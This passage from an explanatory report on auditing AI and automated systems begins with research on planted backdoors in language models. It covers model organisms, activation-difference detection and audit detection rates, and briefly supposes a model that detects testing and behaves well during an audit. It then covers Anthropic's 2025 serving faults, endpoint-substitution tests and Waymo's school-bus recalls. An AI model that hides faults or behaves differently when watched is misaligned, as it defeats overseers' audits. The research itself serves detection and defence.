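The way a fault enters a model can also limit how well an attacker can hide it. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, studied faults that attackers plant only through the labels on training examples. If 2,000 labelled examples are enough to teach a model when to misbehave, an auditor with 2,000 such examples can repeat the training and learn the same rule, so an attacker cannot use this method to plant a rule that is too hard for the auditor to learn. The proof assumes that the auditor knows the training procedure and already has representative examples of inputs that trigger the fault. The result therefore helps an investigator work out what else would trigger a fault after an incident, but it does not help an auditor who does not know whether there is a fault.

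### Do planted faults resemble natural ones?

The main objection to auditing games is that planted faults may be easier to find than faults that arise in ordinary training. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence for this. The researchers compared the internal activity of 33 model organisms with that of the same models before the extra training, using the first five tokens (words or parts of words) of 10,000 unrelated texts. The average difference often revealed the subject of the training. For a model trained on false facts about baking, it translated into words such as "culinary". An agent with this information was more than twice as good at identifying the general aim of the training as agents that could only chat with the model, and more than 30 times as good at identifying specific details.

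A natural fault might leave no such trace, because ordinary training covers many subjects at once. Mixing unrelated text into the extra training removed most of the trace, though in some cases it also weakened the planted behaviour. The comparison also requires a copy of the model from before the fault. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a way to look for unknown behaviours using ordinary text, but this method also requires a clean reference model. A new commercial model may not have one, and the comparison might miss a fault that both models inherited from a shared base.

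Planting a fault can also make it harder to find. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) tested 80 published model organisms and found that the extra training had damaged them. On average, they kept 86% of the original model's score for conversation and 47% of its score for natural-looking reasoning. The researchers then planted the same faults with a gentler training method. A tool that translates internal activity into words tended to recover more of the planted rule when this method restored more of a model's general ability. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that tools that read a model's internals may fail on a model organism because the model is damaged.

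Wang and colleagues recommend checking that a model organism still resembles the original in its abilities, its reasoning and its internal activity. They also suggest blending the original model's weights, W₀, with the altered model's weights, W₁, using W = (1 − q)W₀ + qW₁, where q is between 0 and 1. A smaller q makes the model more natural but weakens the planted behaviour.

Natural faults could also differ from planted ones in ways that no choice of q would reproduce. A model's written reasoning might reveal a natural fault, or the model might detect that it is being tested and behave well throughout the audit.

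The reply to the objection is that only deliberately hidden faults give a measured detection rate. Nobody knows how many natural faults an ordinary model contains, so nobody can say what share an audit has found. This is a good argument for using auditing games to compare audit methods, but a weaker one for applying the measured rate to a real model. On AuditBench, where the same 14 behaviours were trained into models in four ways, the average success rate across tools was 51.3% for the easiest kind of training and 22.2% for the hardest.

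Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model has a serious fault, and uses a method that never raises a false alarm. If the method detects 51% of such faults, a clean audit lowers the chance to about 11%. If it detects only 22%, a clean audit lowers the chance to about 16%. An auditor who does not know which kind of planted fault a natural fault would resemble should rely on the lower detection rate, and a clean audit then changes the estimate very little.

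## Anthropic's 2025 serving faults: copies of one model that were not identical

In August and September 2025, three faults in Anthropic's serving systems made its Claude models give worse answers to some users, while other users of the same models noticed nothing. The faults were in the software that runs the models and in the routing of requests between servers. The auditing games were about finding faults in a model's weights, and even a perfect audit of the weights would have missed these.

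### What a deployed model consists of

A request to a language model first reaches a router, which sends it to a group of similarly configured servers called a server pool. Inference software on the server processes the request in a batch with other users' requests and chooses each token of the answer. A compiler translates this software into instructions for a particular chip, and the numerical precision determines how much the chip rounds its results. Anthropic runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, Nvidia's graphics processors and Google's TPUs, and aims for the same quality on all three.

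Rounding alone can make two copies with the same weights give different answers, because adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The difference rarely matters, but when two tokens are almost equally probable, it can change which one the software chooses, and the rest of the answer depends on that choice.

In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) measured how much inference software affects results by running five models on six inference programs, with the same weights, the same type of chip, and settings that always choose the most probable token. In the most extreme case, a small DeepSeek model solved 78.5% of a set of school mathematics problems with the reference program and 61.9% with another. Most differences were much smaller, and one larger model's scores on the same problems varied by less than a tenth of a point.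 The researchers traced the differences to speed optimisations and to default settings that users seldom check. The DeepSeek model's vulnerability to prompts designed to defeat its safeguards also varied by 8.9 percentage points between programs.

### The three faults

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), published on 17 September, describes what went wrong.

| Fault | Began | Effect | Models affected | Repair |
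|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routing error | 5 August | Some requests went to the wrong server pool | Sonnet 4 | Corrected routing, 4 to 18 September |
| Misconfigured TPU servers | 25 August | Stray Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, syntax errors in code | Opus 4 and 4.1 until 28 August, Sonnet 4 until 2 September | Return to the old configuration |
| Compiler error | 25 or 26 August | The most probable token sometimes disappeared | Haiku 3.5, possibly Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 | Return to the old code, 4 to 12 September, then a new sorting method |

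The routing error sent ordinary requests to servers that Anthropic was preparing for inputs of up to a million tokens. At first, it affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread requests across servers sent many more to the wrong ones, and the share reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. On Amazon's Bedrock service, the share never exceeded 0.18%.

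Some users were affected far more than others because the routing was "sticky", meaning that later messages in a conversation tended to go to the same server as the first. Suppose that 0.8% of 20-message conversations start in the wrong pool and stay there. Those conversations get bad answers throughout, and the rest are normal. If the router instead chose a pool afresh for every message, about 15% of conversations would include a bad answer, but usually only one. Sticky routing therefore produces a few very unhappy users whose reports contradict most other users' experience. Even so, about 30% of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message misrouted during this period.

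Anthropic repaired the misconfigured servers one model at a time. In an early notice quoted by the software developer Willison, Anthropic said it had withdrawn a faulty software update for Opus 4.1 after 56.5 hours of degraded answers and was still withdrawing it for Opus 4. Sonnet 4 kept producing corrupted output until 2 September.

### A workaround that hid the compiler error

To choose a token, Anthropic's software keeps the most probable candidates, up to a combined probability of typically 0.99 or 0.999, and draws one at random. It first has to sort the candidates, which is slow because the probabilities are on many chips. Anthropic therefore used a shortcut called approximate top-k, which finds the most probable tokens quickly and should make mistakes only among improbable ones.

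In December 2024, engineers noticed that the TPU software occasionally dropped the most probable token when the temperature was zero. Temperature controls how random the choice of token is, and at zero the software should always choose the most probable one. The engineers added a workaround and later traced the problem to mismatched numerical precision. The model calculated probabilities in a 16-bit format, but the compiler's default setting allowed some steps to run in 32 bits, so the token ranked most probable could differ between steps.

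In a simplified example, the most probable token has a probability of 0.4012, which the 16-bit format rounds to 0.4004. If one step records the maximum as 0.4012 and the next uses the rounded value but keeps only tokens that reach the maximum, the most probable token is dropped.

In August 2025, Anthropic rewrote the code to fix the mismatch and removed the workaround, which seemed unnecessary. Removing it exposed a separate, latent fault in the compiler that made approximate top-k return completely wrong results for certain batch sizes and model configurations.

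The error was hard to reproduce. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, and the result also depended on which operations ran before or after the sort and whether debugging tools were on. Anthropic eventually switched to an exact sort, which had become fast enough to use.

InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* quotes a commenter, Mike Hearn, who was struck by the apparent absence of unit tests, which are automatic checks of one small piece of code. His criticism is fair because a sort has only one right answer, so a single wrong result proves a fault, whereas a drop in a benchmark score may be due to chance. However, a unit test would have caught this error only if it had used one of the batch sizes that triggered it, with similar operations around the sort.

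InfoQ also quotes Philipp Schmid of Google DeepMind, who wondered whether running on three kinds of chip was worth the trouble. Each kind adds combinations for engineers to check. But a fault in the TPU compiler cannot affect copies on other chips, so the variety limits how far one fault spreads.

### Why the faults took weeks to find

Anthropic opened its investigation in late August, about three weeks after the routing error began. Its benchmarks had not shown the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. If a stray character appears in a calculation but the final answer is right, a benchmark that grades only the answer counts the response as correct. Engineers' spot checks also missed the faults.

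Anthropic also uses canary releases but does not explain why they failed to catch these faults. A canary release catches a fault only if engineers measure something the fault changes, and a small drop in quality is hard to measure in a small group. It also tests an update only under the conditions at the time. The routing error stayed at a low level for more than three weeks, until a change elsewhere in the system made it much worse. A fault that depends on batch size may also stay hidden if the canary servers use different batch sizes from the rest of the fleet.

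Users noticed the problem, but Anthropic could not at first distinguish their complaints from the usual variation in feedback. The three faults overlapped and produced different symptoms on different platforms, so the complaints seemed to have no common cause. When complaints surged on 29 August, engineers did not immediately connect them with that day's routine load-balancing change. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported.

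Anthropic has since developed evaluations that better distinguish working from broken versions of its software and promised to run quality checks continuously on the systems that serve users. It added a test for unexpected characters before each release and said it would build tools to investigate complaints without weakening privacy.

### Comparing server pools

Running more evaluations helps much less than running them on the right servers. Suppose a healthy server completes 90% of test tasks and a faulty one completes 60%. If 0.8% of requests reach faulty servers, the overall success rate falls from 90% to 89.76%. An engineer might try to detect this drop by comparing a sample from before the fault began with one from after.

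For a test with 5% significance and 80% power (an 80% chance of detecting a real difference), the number of requests needed in each sample is roughly

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. The constant is (1.96 + 0.84)², from the normal distribution.

| Share of requests reaching faulty servers | Overall success rate | Requests needed in each sample |
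|---|---|---|
| 0.18% (the peak on Bedrock) | 89.95% | 4.9 million |
| 0.8% (Anthropic's own service in early August) | 89.76% | 250,000 |
| 2% | 89.4% | 40,000 |
| 16% (the worst hour) | 85.2% | 740 |
| 100% (the faulty pool tested separately) | 60% | 29 |

The success rates are invented, but the pattern does not depend on them. Halving the affected share halves the difference in the overall rate, which roughly quadruples the sample needed. Comparing the faulty pool directly with a healthy one avoids this dilution and requires only 29 requests from each, or slightly more with an exact test.

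The engineer does not have to know in advance which pool is faulty. With 20 pools, the engineer can compare each one with a healthy reference at a stricter significance level of 0.25%, to allow for the 20 comparisons. This takes about 55 requests per pool, or 1,100 in total, still far fewer than 250,000. The engineer should send every pool the same test tasks, because users' requests may be harder in some pools than in others.

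This is stratified sampling, grouped by server instead of by subject. Sampling units makes sense here, as it does for defective processor cores, provided the engineer records the property that the fault depends on. Grouping results by pool would have exposed the routing error quickly, but the compiler error depended partly on batch size, which might vary from minute to minute within a pool.

### A second set of faults in 2026

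In April 2026, Anthropic traced another series of complaints to three changes in Claude Code and related products. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the problems came from the product layer, which controls what is sent to the model. The weights, servers and inference software were all sound this time.

On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning to make the tool faster, then reversed the change on 7 April after users objected. On 26 March, it introduced a change meant to delete old reasoning once, when a user resumed a session after more than an hour. A programming error repeated the deletion at every later turn, which made Claude seem forgetful and repetitive. On 16 April, Anthropic added an instruction to keep answers short, which made Claude's code worse. It removed the instruction on 20 April, after a broader set of tests showed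 a 3% drop on one evaluation.

InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) notes that users described very different symptoms depending on when they used the tool and which features they relied on. As in 2025, internal evaluations did not reproduce the problems at first. Fortune (2026) reported that some customers had cancelled their subscriptions and felt "gaslit" by Anthropic's response to their complaints.

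As with the compiler error, an unrelated change hid the deletion error. This change, to how Claude Code displays reasoning, suppressed the error in most sessions, including those in which engineers tested the public version. The error had already passed human and automated code review, unit tests and staff use. Anthropic now plans to have more employees use the exact version that customers have. It will also release any change that might reduce quality more gradually, with a waiting period and wider tests.

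### Testing an endpoint from outside

Customers see only an endpoint, the address their software sends requests to, and not the server pools behind it. Several companies may offer endpoints for the same model. Researchers have developed tests for whether two endpoints serve the same model, or whether one endpoint has changed over time.

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) treats this as a two-sample problem. The auditor sends the same prompts to a trusted copy and to the endpoint, collects several answers to each, and measures how often pairs of answers have the same token in the same position. Suppose that, for each source, two of its answers agree at 60% of positions on average, but answers from different sources agree at only 50%. The distance between the sources is then 0.6 + 0.6 − 2 × 0.5, or 0.2. For identical models it should be close to zero. To check whether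 0.2 could be chance, the auditor can shuffle the answers between the two groups many times and see how often the distance is at least that large.

With about 10 answers to each of 25 prompts, the test had a median power of 77.4% against models that the researchers had compressed or watermarked. It was much weaker at detecting a mild reduction in numerical precision. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models and found that 11 differed from the weights Meta had released. Each test cost less than a dollar.

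Repeating such a test every hour is expensive, so later researchers looked for cheaper signals. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent a single letter to an endpoint and recorded the probabilities it reported for the first token of its answer. On a set of slightly altered models, their method scored 0.915, compared with 0.670 for the test by Gao and colleagues, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. Hourly checks would cost 14 cents a year at one model's prices. The researchers monitored 189 endpoints for over four months and found 37 suspected changes, but had no independent record of which were real. Only 23% of the endpoints they could reach reported the probabilities, and the method does not distinguish a new model from new hardware.

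*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) removed the need for reported probabilities. The method uses prompts on which two tokens are almost tied for first place, so at temperature zero even a tiny change to the model can make it output one of them every time. The method scored 0.9 for about $2 a year, and the researchers found suitable prompts for 73% to 78% of 131 endpoints. They monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and detected eight lasting changes. One provider's public log confirmed one of these changes, in which a Mistral model was replaced with a different model.

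These methods work best when a change affects every request. Each check in the 2026 study used at most 15 requests. If 0.8% of requests go to the wrong pool, 15 requests have about an 11% chance of reaching it at least once, and one odd answer might not be enough to raise an alarm. If 16% do, the chance of reaching it is about 93%. An outsider could therefore have seen signs of Anthropic's routing error at its peak but would probably have missed it for most of August.

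### Honest differences and partial substitution

A very sensitive test has the opposite problem of raising false alarms, because honest providers may add their own instructions, change the temperature or use other inference software while running the same model. *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared several tests on endpoints with such harmless changes. The test by Gao and colleagues detected all 60 cases where a different model had been substituted, but it also raised false alarms in 29 of 30 cases where the model was the same.

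Their own method uses questions about obscure facts, near the edge of a model's knowledge. A model often gives the same answer to such a question each time, even if it is wrong, while other models answer differently. The auditor collects these questions, measures how often the genuine model disagrees with its own earlier answers, and tests whether the endpoint disagrees with those answers significantly more often. The method detected all 60 substitutions with no false alarms. Fang and colleagues also applied it to 28 reseller endpoints and flagged seven, six of which supposedly served Claude models. A flag shows that an endpoint's answers were inconsistent with the genuine model's, but does not prove that the reseller was cheating.

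The knowledge test works well for catching a reseller who substitutes a cheaper model for every request. It works less well for serving faults like Anthropic's, because occasionally dropping a token doesn't change a model's factual knowledge. It is also less sensitive if the reseller diverts only some requests. In simulations, 15% to 55% of requests, depending on the models, had to go to the substitute for the test to have a 95% chance of detecting it. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) describes a method that estimates the diverted share directly, but in the comparison by Fang and colleagues, that method missed 12 of the 60 complete substitutions and raised six false alarms.

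Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, found a way to detect smaller shares. The auditor runs the genuine model locally and calculates how surprising each answer is to it:

z = Σ(s_t − H_t) / √(Σσ_t²).

Here s_t is the negative logarithm of the probability of the token at position t, H_t is its expected value, and σ_t² is its variance. Answers from the genuine model should have a z near 0, and few should exceed 3. An honest provider's settings usually shift all the scores together, so the auditor first adjusts the temperature in the calculation until the scores centre on zero. A partial substitution still leaves a few answers with high scores, so the auditor counts those with z above 3 and compares the number with a limit based on 16 to 19 legitimate ways of running the model.

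When 10% of 200 requests went to a substitute, API-TAIL had at least a 69% chance of detecting it in 13 of 16 experiments. Its false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% on each of 26 ordinary honest endpoints. Under the same conditions, the test by Gao and colleagues detected nothing after Mei and colleagues adjusted it to tolerate honest differences. But API-TAIL almost never detected one deployment of the claimed model's previous version when answers were long. It also requires the model's weights, so customers cannot use it to check Claude.

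A provider has the weights, so it can run a stricter check. *API-TAIL* and similar methods compare distributions of answers because the auditor does not know which random numbers the endpoint used to choose its tokens. *DiFR* (2025) describes a check that uses the same random seed as the server. The checker can then compute which token a healthy copy should choose at each position, apart from small rounding differences, and look for errors token by token. A provider that ran this check on every server pool could look for faults without waiting for a benchmark score to fall.

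## Waymo's robotaxis and stopped school buses: monitoring a fleet and checking the repair

A car passing a stopped school bus is easier to recognise as a failure than a language model giving a slightly worse answer. All 50 US states require drivers to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls more than 3,000 vehicles over faulty software*. In the autumn of 2025, driverless taxis run by Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, repeatedly broke this rule. Waymo traced the problem to a software release, updated every car by 17 November and filed a recall in December. More violations followed, and a year later the federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), was still investigating whether the repair had worked.

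### How a new prediction method made cars drive on

A self-driving car predicts what other road users are about to do and plans its own path accordingly. Waymo's software also had features to keep the car from blocking priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the form on which a manufacturer explains a defect to the regulator, NHTSA, describes how these two functions combined to cause the violations.

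The release of 20 August 2025 changed the prediction method. Cars with this release still slowed or stopped for school buses, but the software sometimes then calculated that the car was in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle. The car then drove on to clear the road while the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. Clearing the road makes sense when a city bus is trying to pull out, but not when a school bus has stopped so that children can cross.

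The features for clearing the road had been in earlier releases without causing this behaviour. As with the compiler error at Anthropic, a change elsewhere in the software exposed an existing weakness. Testing the new prediction method alone might have found nothing wrong.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 August 2025 | Waymo issues the release, which reaches most of the fleet in mid-September |
| 22 September | First known event: a car slows to 5 mph for a school bus, then drives on |
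| 25 September | First of 12 citations that Waymo links to the fault |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens an inquiry |
| 30 October | Waymo decides to send out a repair ahead of its normal release schedule |
| 5 to 17 November | Waymo updates the cars in stages |
| 10 December | Waymo files a recall covering 3,067 vehicles |
| 6 November 2026 | NHTSA opens a second inquiry, into the repair |

### What "100%" means

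Waymo entered 100% on the recall form as the estimated percentage of vehicles with the defect. The estimate is often much lower for a physical part. A manufacturer that expects 1,000 cars to have air bags from a bad batch may recall 100,000 because it cannot tell from the outside which cars have the defect. Waymo's cars all had the same software, so they all had the fault.

The percentage does not show how often the fault caused a violation. The correct entry would still have been 100% if each car had passed only one in every 500 stopped buses.

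The form's "production dates" run from 20 August to 5 November 2025. These are the dates of two software releases, so the cars themselves could be older. Waymo used its records of the software on each vehicle to decide which cars to include.

### Who noticed the violations

Waymo's own monitoring recorded the first known event, but Waymo recognised its importance only later. In October, its engineers investigated a rise in how often its cars passed stopped buses, which led them to the cause. A single violation could have had many explanations, but a rise soon after a new release suggested a software fault.

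The federal inquiry began with a television report. The Atlanta station WXIA-TV showed a Waymo car driving around a school bus, according to KIOS's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025). NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), which opened the inquiry, lists this one media report and no reports from the manufacturer. The car had come out of a side street and stopped, then driven across the front of the bus and down its left side, close to children who were getting off. This also happened on 22 September, so it may be the event that Waymo's monitoring recorded, but Waymo gave no location for that event.

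After seeing one video, NHTSA judged that similar incidents had very likely happened before, because Waymo's fleet was driving about two million miles a week.

School districts had more evidence. The bus in a later Austin incident had several outside cameras, including some on its stop arms to record vehicles that fail to stop. By late November, the Austin school district had documented 19 incidents since the start of the school year, and Atlanta's schools knew of six by 5 December.

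Cameras on school buses can catch violations that a car's own records miss. If the car's software does not recognise that a bus has stopped for children, the car may drive past it and record nothing unusual, so the fault that causes the violation also hides it from the company. Bus cameras do not depend on the car's software, but they detect violations only on routes that have them and in districts where somebody reviews the recordings.

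### What US crash reports leave out

Companies that make or operate self-driving cars in the United States must report certain crashes to NHTSA. The current rules are in NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), which took effect on 16 June 2025. The order defines a crash as a physical impact that causes, or allegedly causes, damage, injury or death. Companies must report a crash only if the automated system was on at some point between 30 seconds before the crash began and when it ended.

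A company has five days to report a crash involving a self-driving car if it kills someone, sends someone to hospital, strikes a pedestrian or other vulnerable road user, sets off an air bag or leads to a vehicle being towed. It must report less serious crashes by the 15th of the following month if the damage probably exceeds $1,000, and in some cases even if the damage is less. The law firm Sidley concludes in *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles* that the 2025 amendment significantly eased some duties but kept the basic structure.

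None of the violations in Waymo's recall led to a collision, so the order did not require Waymo to report them. But when a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026, Waymo informed NHTSA the same day and filed the required report five days later (NHTSA, 2026). The child had minor injuries, and NHTSA opened an inquiry.

NHTSA can also investigate incidents without a crash, but it first has to learn about them. Suppose that one in 1,000 illegal passes ends in a collision. At 1.5 passes a week, the rate of citations in the Waymo case, a regulator that relied on crash reports would wait nearly 13 years on average for the first one. A duty to report these violations, or at least how often they occur, would expose such a fault much sooner.

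### How much driving it took to find the fault

About eight weeks passed between the first known event and the end of the update. At two million miles a week, the fleet drove roughly 16 million miles in that time. Twelve citations over that distance is 0.75 per million miles. If citations arrive at random at this rate, the chance of getting none in a million miles is e^(−0.75), or about 47%. A developer that relied on citations to find the fault would therefore have missed it in almost half of million-mile tests.

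With only 12 citations, the rate is uncertain. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 6 to 21 citations in 16 million miles, so the chance of missing the fault could be from 27% to 68%. At the central estimate, the developer would need about four million miles for a 95% chance of at least one citation.

Waymo's fleet drove that far in two weeks. NHTSA estimated in October that the fleet had 2,000 cars, so each drove about 1,000 miles a week. A single car would have received a citation about once every 26 years.

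Citations also undercount violations, because someone has to see or record the car, identify it and decide to act. The first known violation led to no citation. If only one violation in five led to a citation, there would have been 60 violations, or one per 270,000 miles, and a million-mile trial would have had only about a 2% chance of encountering none. But the testers would have had to recognise the violation themselves rather than wait for a citation.

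Miles are a poor measure of exposure to this fault, because a car can drive all night or all weekend without meeting a school bus. Suppose a car meets a stopped school bus once every 5,000 miles. The 16 million miles would then include 3,200 encounters, and 60 violations would be about one per 53 encounters. A developer that staged encounters on a test track or in simulation would need about 160 for a 95% chance of seeing a violation. This would be far cheaper than driving 800,000 miles to meet the same number of buses. The staged encounters would have to resemble real ones closely, because a car alone on a track with a bus might never calculate that it was blocking anyone.

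These encounter figures are invented, but Waymo should be able to supply real ones. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), sent on 3 December, NHTSA asked how many times each car had encountered a stopped school bus, how Waymo had learned of each incident, and which software version the car was running.

Counting encounters also makes it easier to compare different times of year. If violations per mile fall in July, the likely reason is that schools are closed.

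### Violations after the update

The update stopped the software from prioritizing clearing the road over staying stopped for a school bus. It also included other changes to how cars behave around buses. In an ordinary recall, manufacturers have to persuade owners to bring their cars in, and some never do. Waymo owned all the cars, and it had finished installing the update more than three weeks before it filed the recall. As with Volkswagen's failed recall, installing the new software did not prove that it worked.

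On 24 November, NHTSA asked Waymo whether it had developed a software fix and, if so, whether it would file a recall (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). On 2 December, Waymo's Safety Board decided to file one after reviewing information that included how often human drivers pass school buses illegally.

Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, claimed that the update had improved performance "to a level better than human drivers", according to KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025). But the Austin school district told NHTSA about five more incidents in November, after Waymo said it had updated the software, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Some of those cars may not have had the update yet, because it didn't reach the whole fleet until 17 November. By 1 December, however,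 the district had also issued its 20th citation. A district spokesperson told CBS News that the citation came after Waymo said it had fixed the problem.

One citation in two weeks is weak evidence either way. If the update had changed nothing and citations had continued at the earlier rate of 1.5 a week, Waymo would have expected three, with about a 20% chance of receiving one or none. Thanksgiving also shortened the second school week.

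A violation on 12 January 2026 had a different immediate cause. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) is a preliminary account by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents. A Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus that was picking up children. It sent a question to a remote assistance worker in Michigan, asking whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Four other vehicles had already passed the bus while the Waymo car was stationary, and another followed it. Austin reported a further incident two days later, involving a bus on a route for children with special needs.

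### The second inquiry and Waymo's reply

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall has fixed the defect. It covers 2,895 Waymo vehicles, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). The agency had found that most of the incidents it knew about happened after the repair date, though it has not published the total. It will also try to "identify the causes of the conditions leading to the post-remedy reports", as quoted in Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* (2026).

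Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements" and had received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

NHTSA's finding and Waymo's reply can both be true. Most incidents could have come after the repair even if it greatly reduced the rate, because the period after it was much longer. For example, three incidents a week for nine school weeks before the repair would total 27, while one a week for 30 school weeks after it would total 30. To judge the repair, NHTSA needs the number of encounters with stopped school buses in each period as well as the number of incidents.

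Waymo has received no citations since March, which is fairly strong evidence of improvement. There were about 20 school weeks between the end of March and early November, and at the 2025 rate Waymo would have received about 30 citations in that time. By the same reasoning as the 3/n bound, none in 20 weeks suggests a rate below 0.15 a week, a tenth of the 2025 rate. This assumes that police and schools looked for violations as carefully as before.

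But the record does not show that the November 2025 update was responsible. Waymo did not specify in its reply how many citations it received between the update and March, and it may have changed its software or its remote assistance again since then. Waymo also supports further discussion of how recall procedures should apply to software that companies keep updating, according to Ecoloauto's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026). A recall describes one repair, but a year later the cars may be running software that has changed in many other ways.

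### One symptom with several causes

A witness who sees a car pass a stopped bus cannot tell why it did so. The software may have directed the car to clear the road, as in the recall. A remote worker may have given the wrong answer, as in January. The car may also have failed to recognise the bus or its signals, and the question it sent to the remote worker in January suggests that its software could not identify them on its own.

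Suppose that cars pass 20 of every 1,000 stopped buses: 12 because they try to clear the road, five because of remote workers and three because they fail to recognise the signals. A perfect repair of the first fault would leave eight violations per 1,000, a fall of 60%. If a single fault caused all 20 violations, a repair that worked 60% of the time would produce the same fall, so counting violations can't distinguish the two cases. Engineers should improve an incomplete repair, but if the repair is perfect, Waymo should leave it alone and train its remote workers better.

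The incidents in 2025 may also have had more than one cause. Austin and Atlanta together reported 26 incidents by 5 December, but Waymo linked only 12 citations to the fault in its recall. Some of the other incidents may not have led to citations, but some may have had a different cause.

Waymo's recall covers one fault, in which cars drive on to avoid blocking another vehicle. NHTSA's first inquiry covered any car that passed a bus with its stop arm out, and the agency asked specifically about the role of remote assistance. Waymo may therefore have repaired the fault in its recall without solving the problem that concerned NHTSA.

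### How to show that a repair worked

Engineers can start by replaying recordings of the earlier violations in simulation. The old software should drive on, and the updated software should stay still. If the old software does not repeat the violation, the simulation is missing something important, and a good result from the updated software means little. They should then vary the traffic, the road layout and the bus's position, because an update may fix the recorded cases but not similar ones.

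The next step is to count failures per encounter on real roads, separately for each software version. If the old software illegally passed one in 53 stopped buses, 160 encounters without a violation would be good evidence of some improvement, and about 1,600 without a violation would be good evidence of a tenfold improvement. A fleet that encounters hundreds of stopped buses a week could collect this evidence within one school term.

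Waymo released the update gradually, so cars with the old and new software were on the road at the same time between 5 and 17 November. This allowed another comparison, but citations were too rare for it to be informative. The fleet drove about 3.4 million miles in those 12 days. If half of those miles were on the new software, the updated cars had about a 28% chance of receiving no citations even if the update had no effect. Counting all violations, or near misses such as a car that starts to move and then stops again, would make the comparison more useful.

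Investigators should also establish the cause of every violation that occurred after the repair. NHTSA asked Waymo for video of each incident, along with the car's planned path and its predictions of what other road users would do. If these show that the car again tried to clear the road for the bus, the repair failed, but it may have worked if the car was waiting for a remote worker. Recordings from school buses would help check whether Waymo's list of incidents is complete.

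Finally, the repair must not create a new danger. Waymo changed when its cars stay stopped and when they clear the road, so its engineers should check that the cars still make way for ambulances.

### Flooded roads and freeway construction

Waymo filed two more recalls in the first half of 2026, again with the defect in 100% of the vehicles. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) concerns a car that detected deep water on a 40 mph road, slowed but still drove into it. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) concerns cars that entered freeway construction zones, either because they failed to recognise the zone or because they prioritised avoiding other hazards.

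| | Flooded roads | Freeway construction zones |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | 3,791 | 3,871 |
| Incidents described in the recall | One car on 20 April | Six events in Phoenix in April, seven cars near San Francisco on 18 May |
| First response | Restrictions the same day on where and when cars could drive | Restrictions on freeway driving |
| Software repair | Still in development when Waymo filed the recall | In all driverless cars by 29 June |

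Waymo recalled 3,791 cars for the flooding fault after a single event. Before it had a software repair, it kept cars away from roads with a high risk of flooding. This protects people only if Waymo can predict where the risk is. In May, it paused service in Georgia and Texas because cars were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* (2026).

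The freeway repair was also insufficient. Three Waymo cars later entered a construction closure near Burlingame, and on 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways. The department noted that these incidents came after Waymo had taken corrective action. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* (2026) reports that Waymo stopped freeway driving nationwide and filed another recall for closed freeway lanes on 19 November, before the remedy was finished. The new incidents may have had a different cause from those in the spring, but the restriction protects construction workers either way.

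### Projecting the risk to a whole fleet

A regulator often has to decide whether a fleet can keep operating until a repair is ready. One way is to estimate how many accidents the fault would cause if nobody fixed it. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) did this after a Boeing 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea in October 2018, killing 189 people. Investigators linked the crash to MCAS, flight-control software that could push the aircraft's nose down.

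The FAA's analysis predicted at least 15 more fatal crashes over the lifetime of a fleet of 4,800 aircraft if the design flaw remained, according to Roll Call (2019). Good Morning America gives that lifetime as about 45 years. Aerospace America, however, quotes the chairman of the House transportation committee as saying "as many as 15", which would make 15 the maximum rather than the minimum.

The basic arithmetic of such a projection is

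expected accidents = aircraft × years × flights per aircraft per year × chance of an accident per flight.

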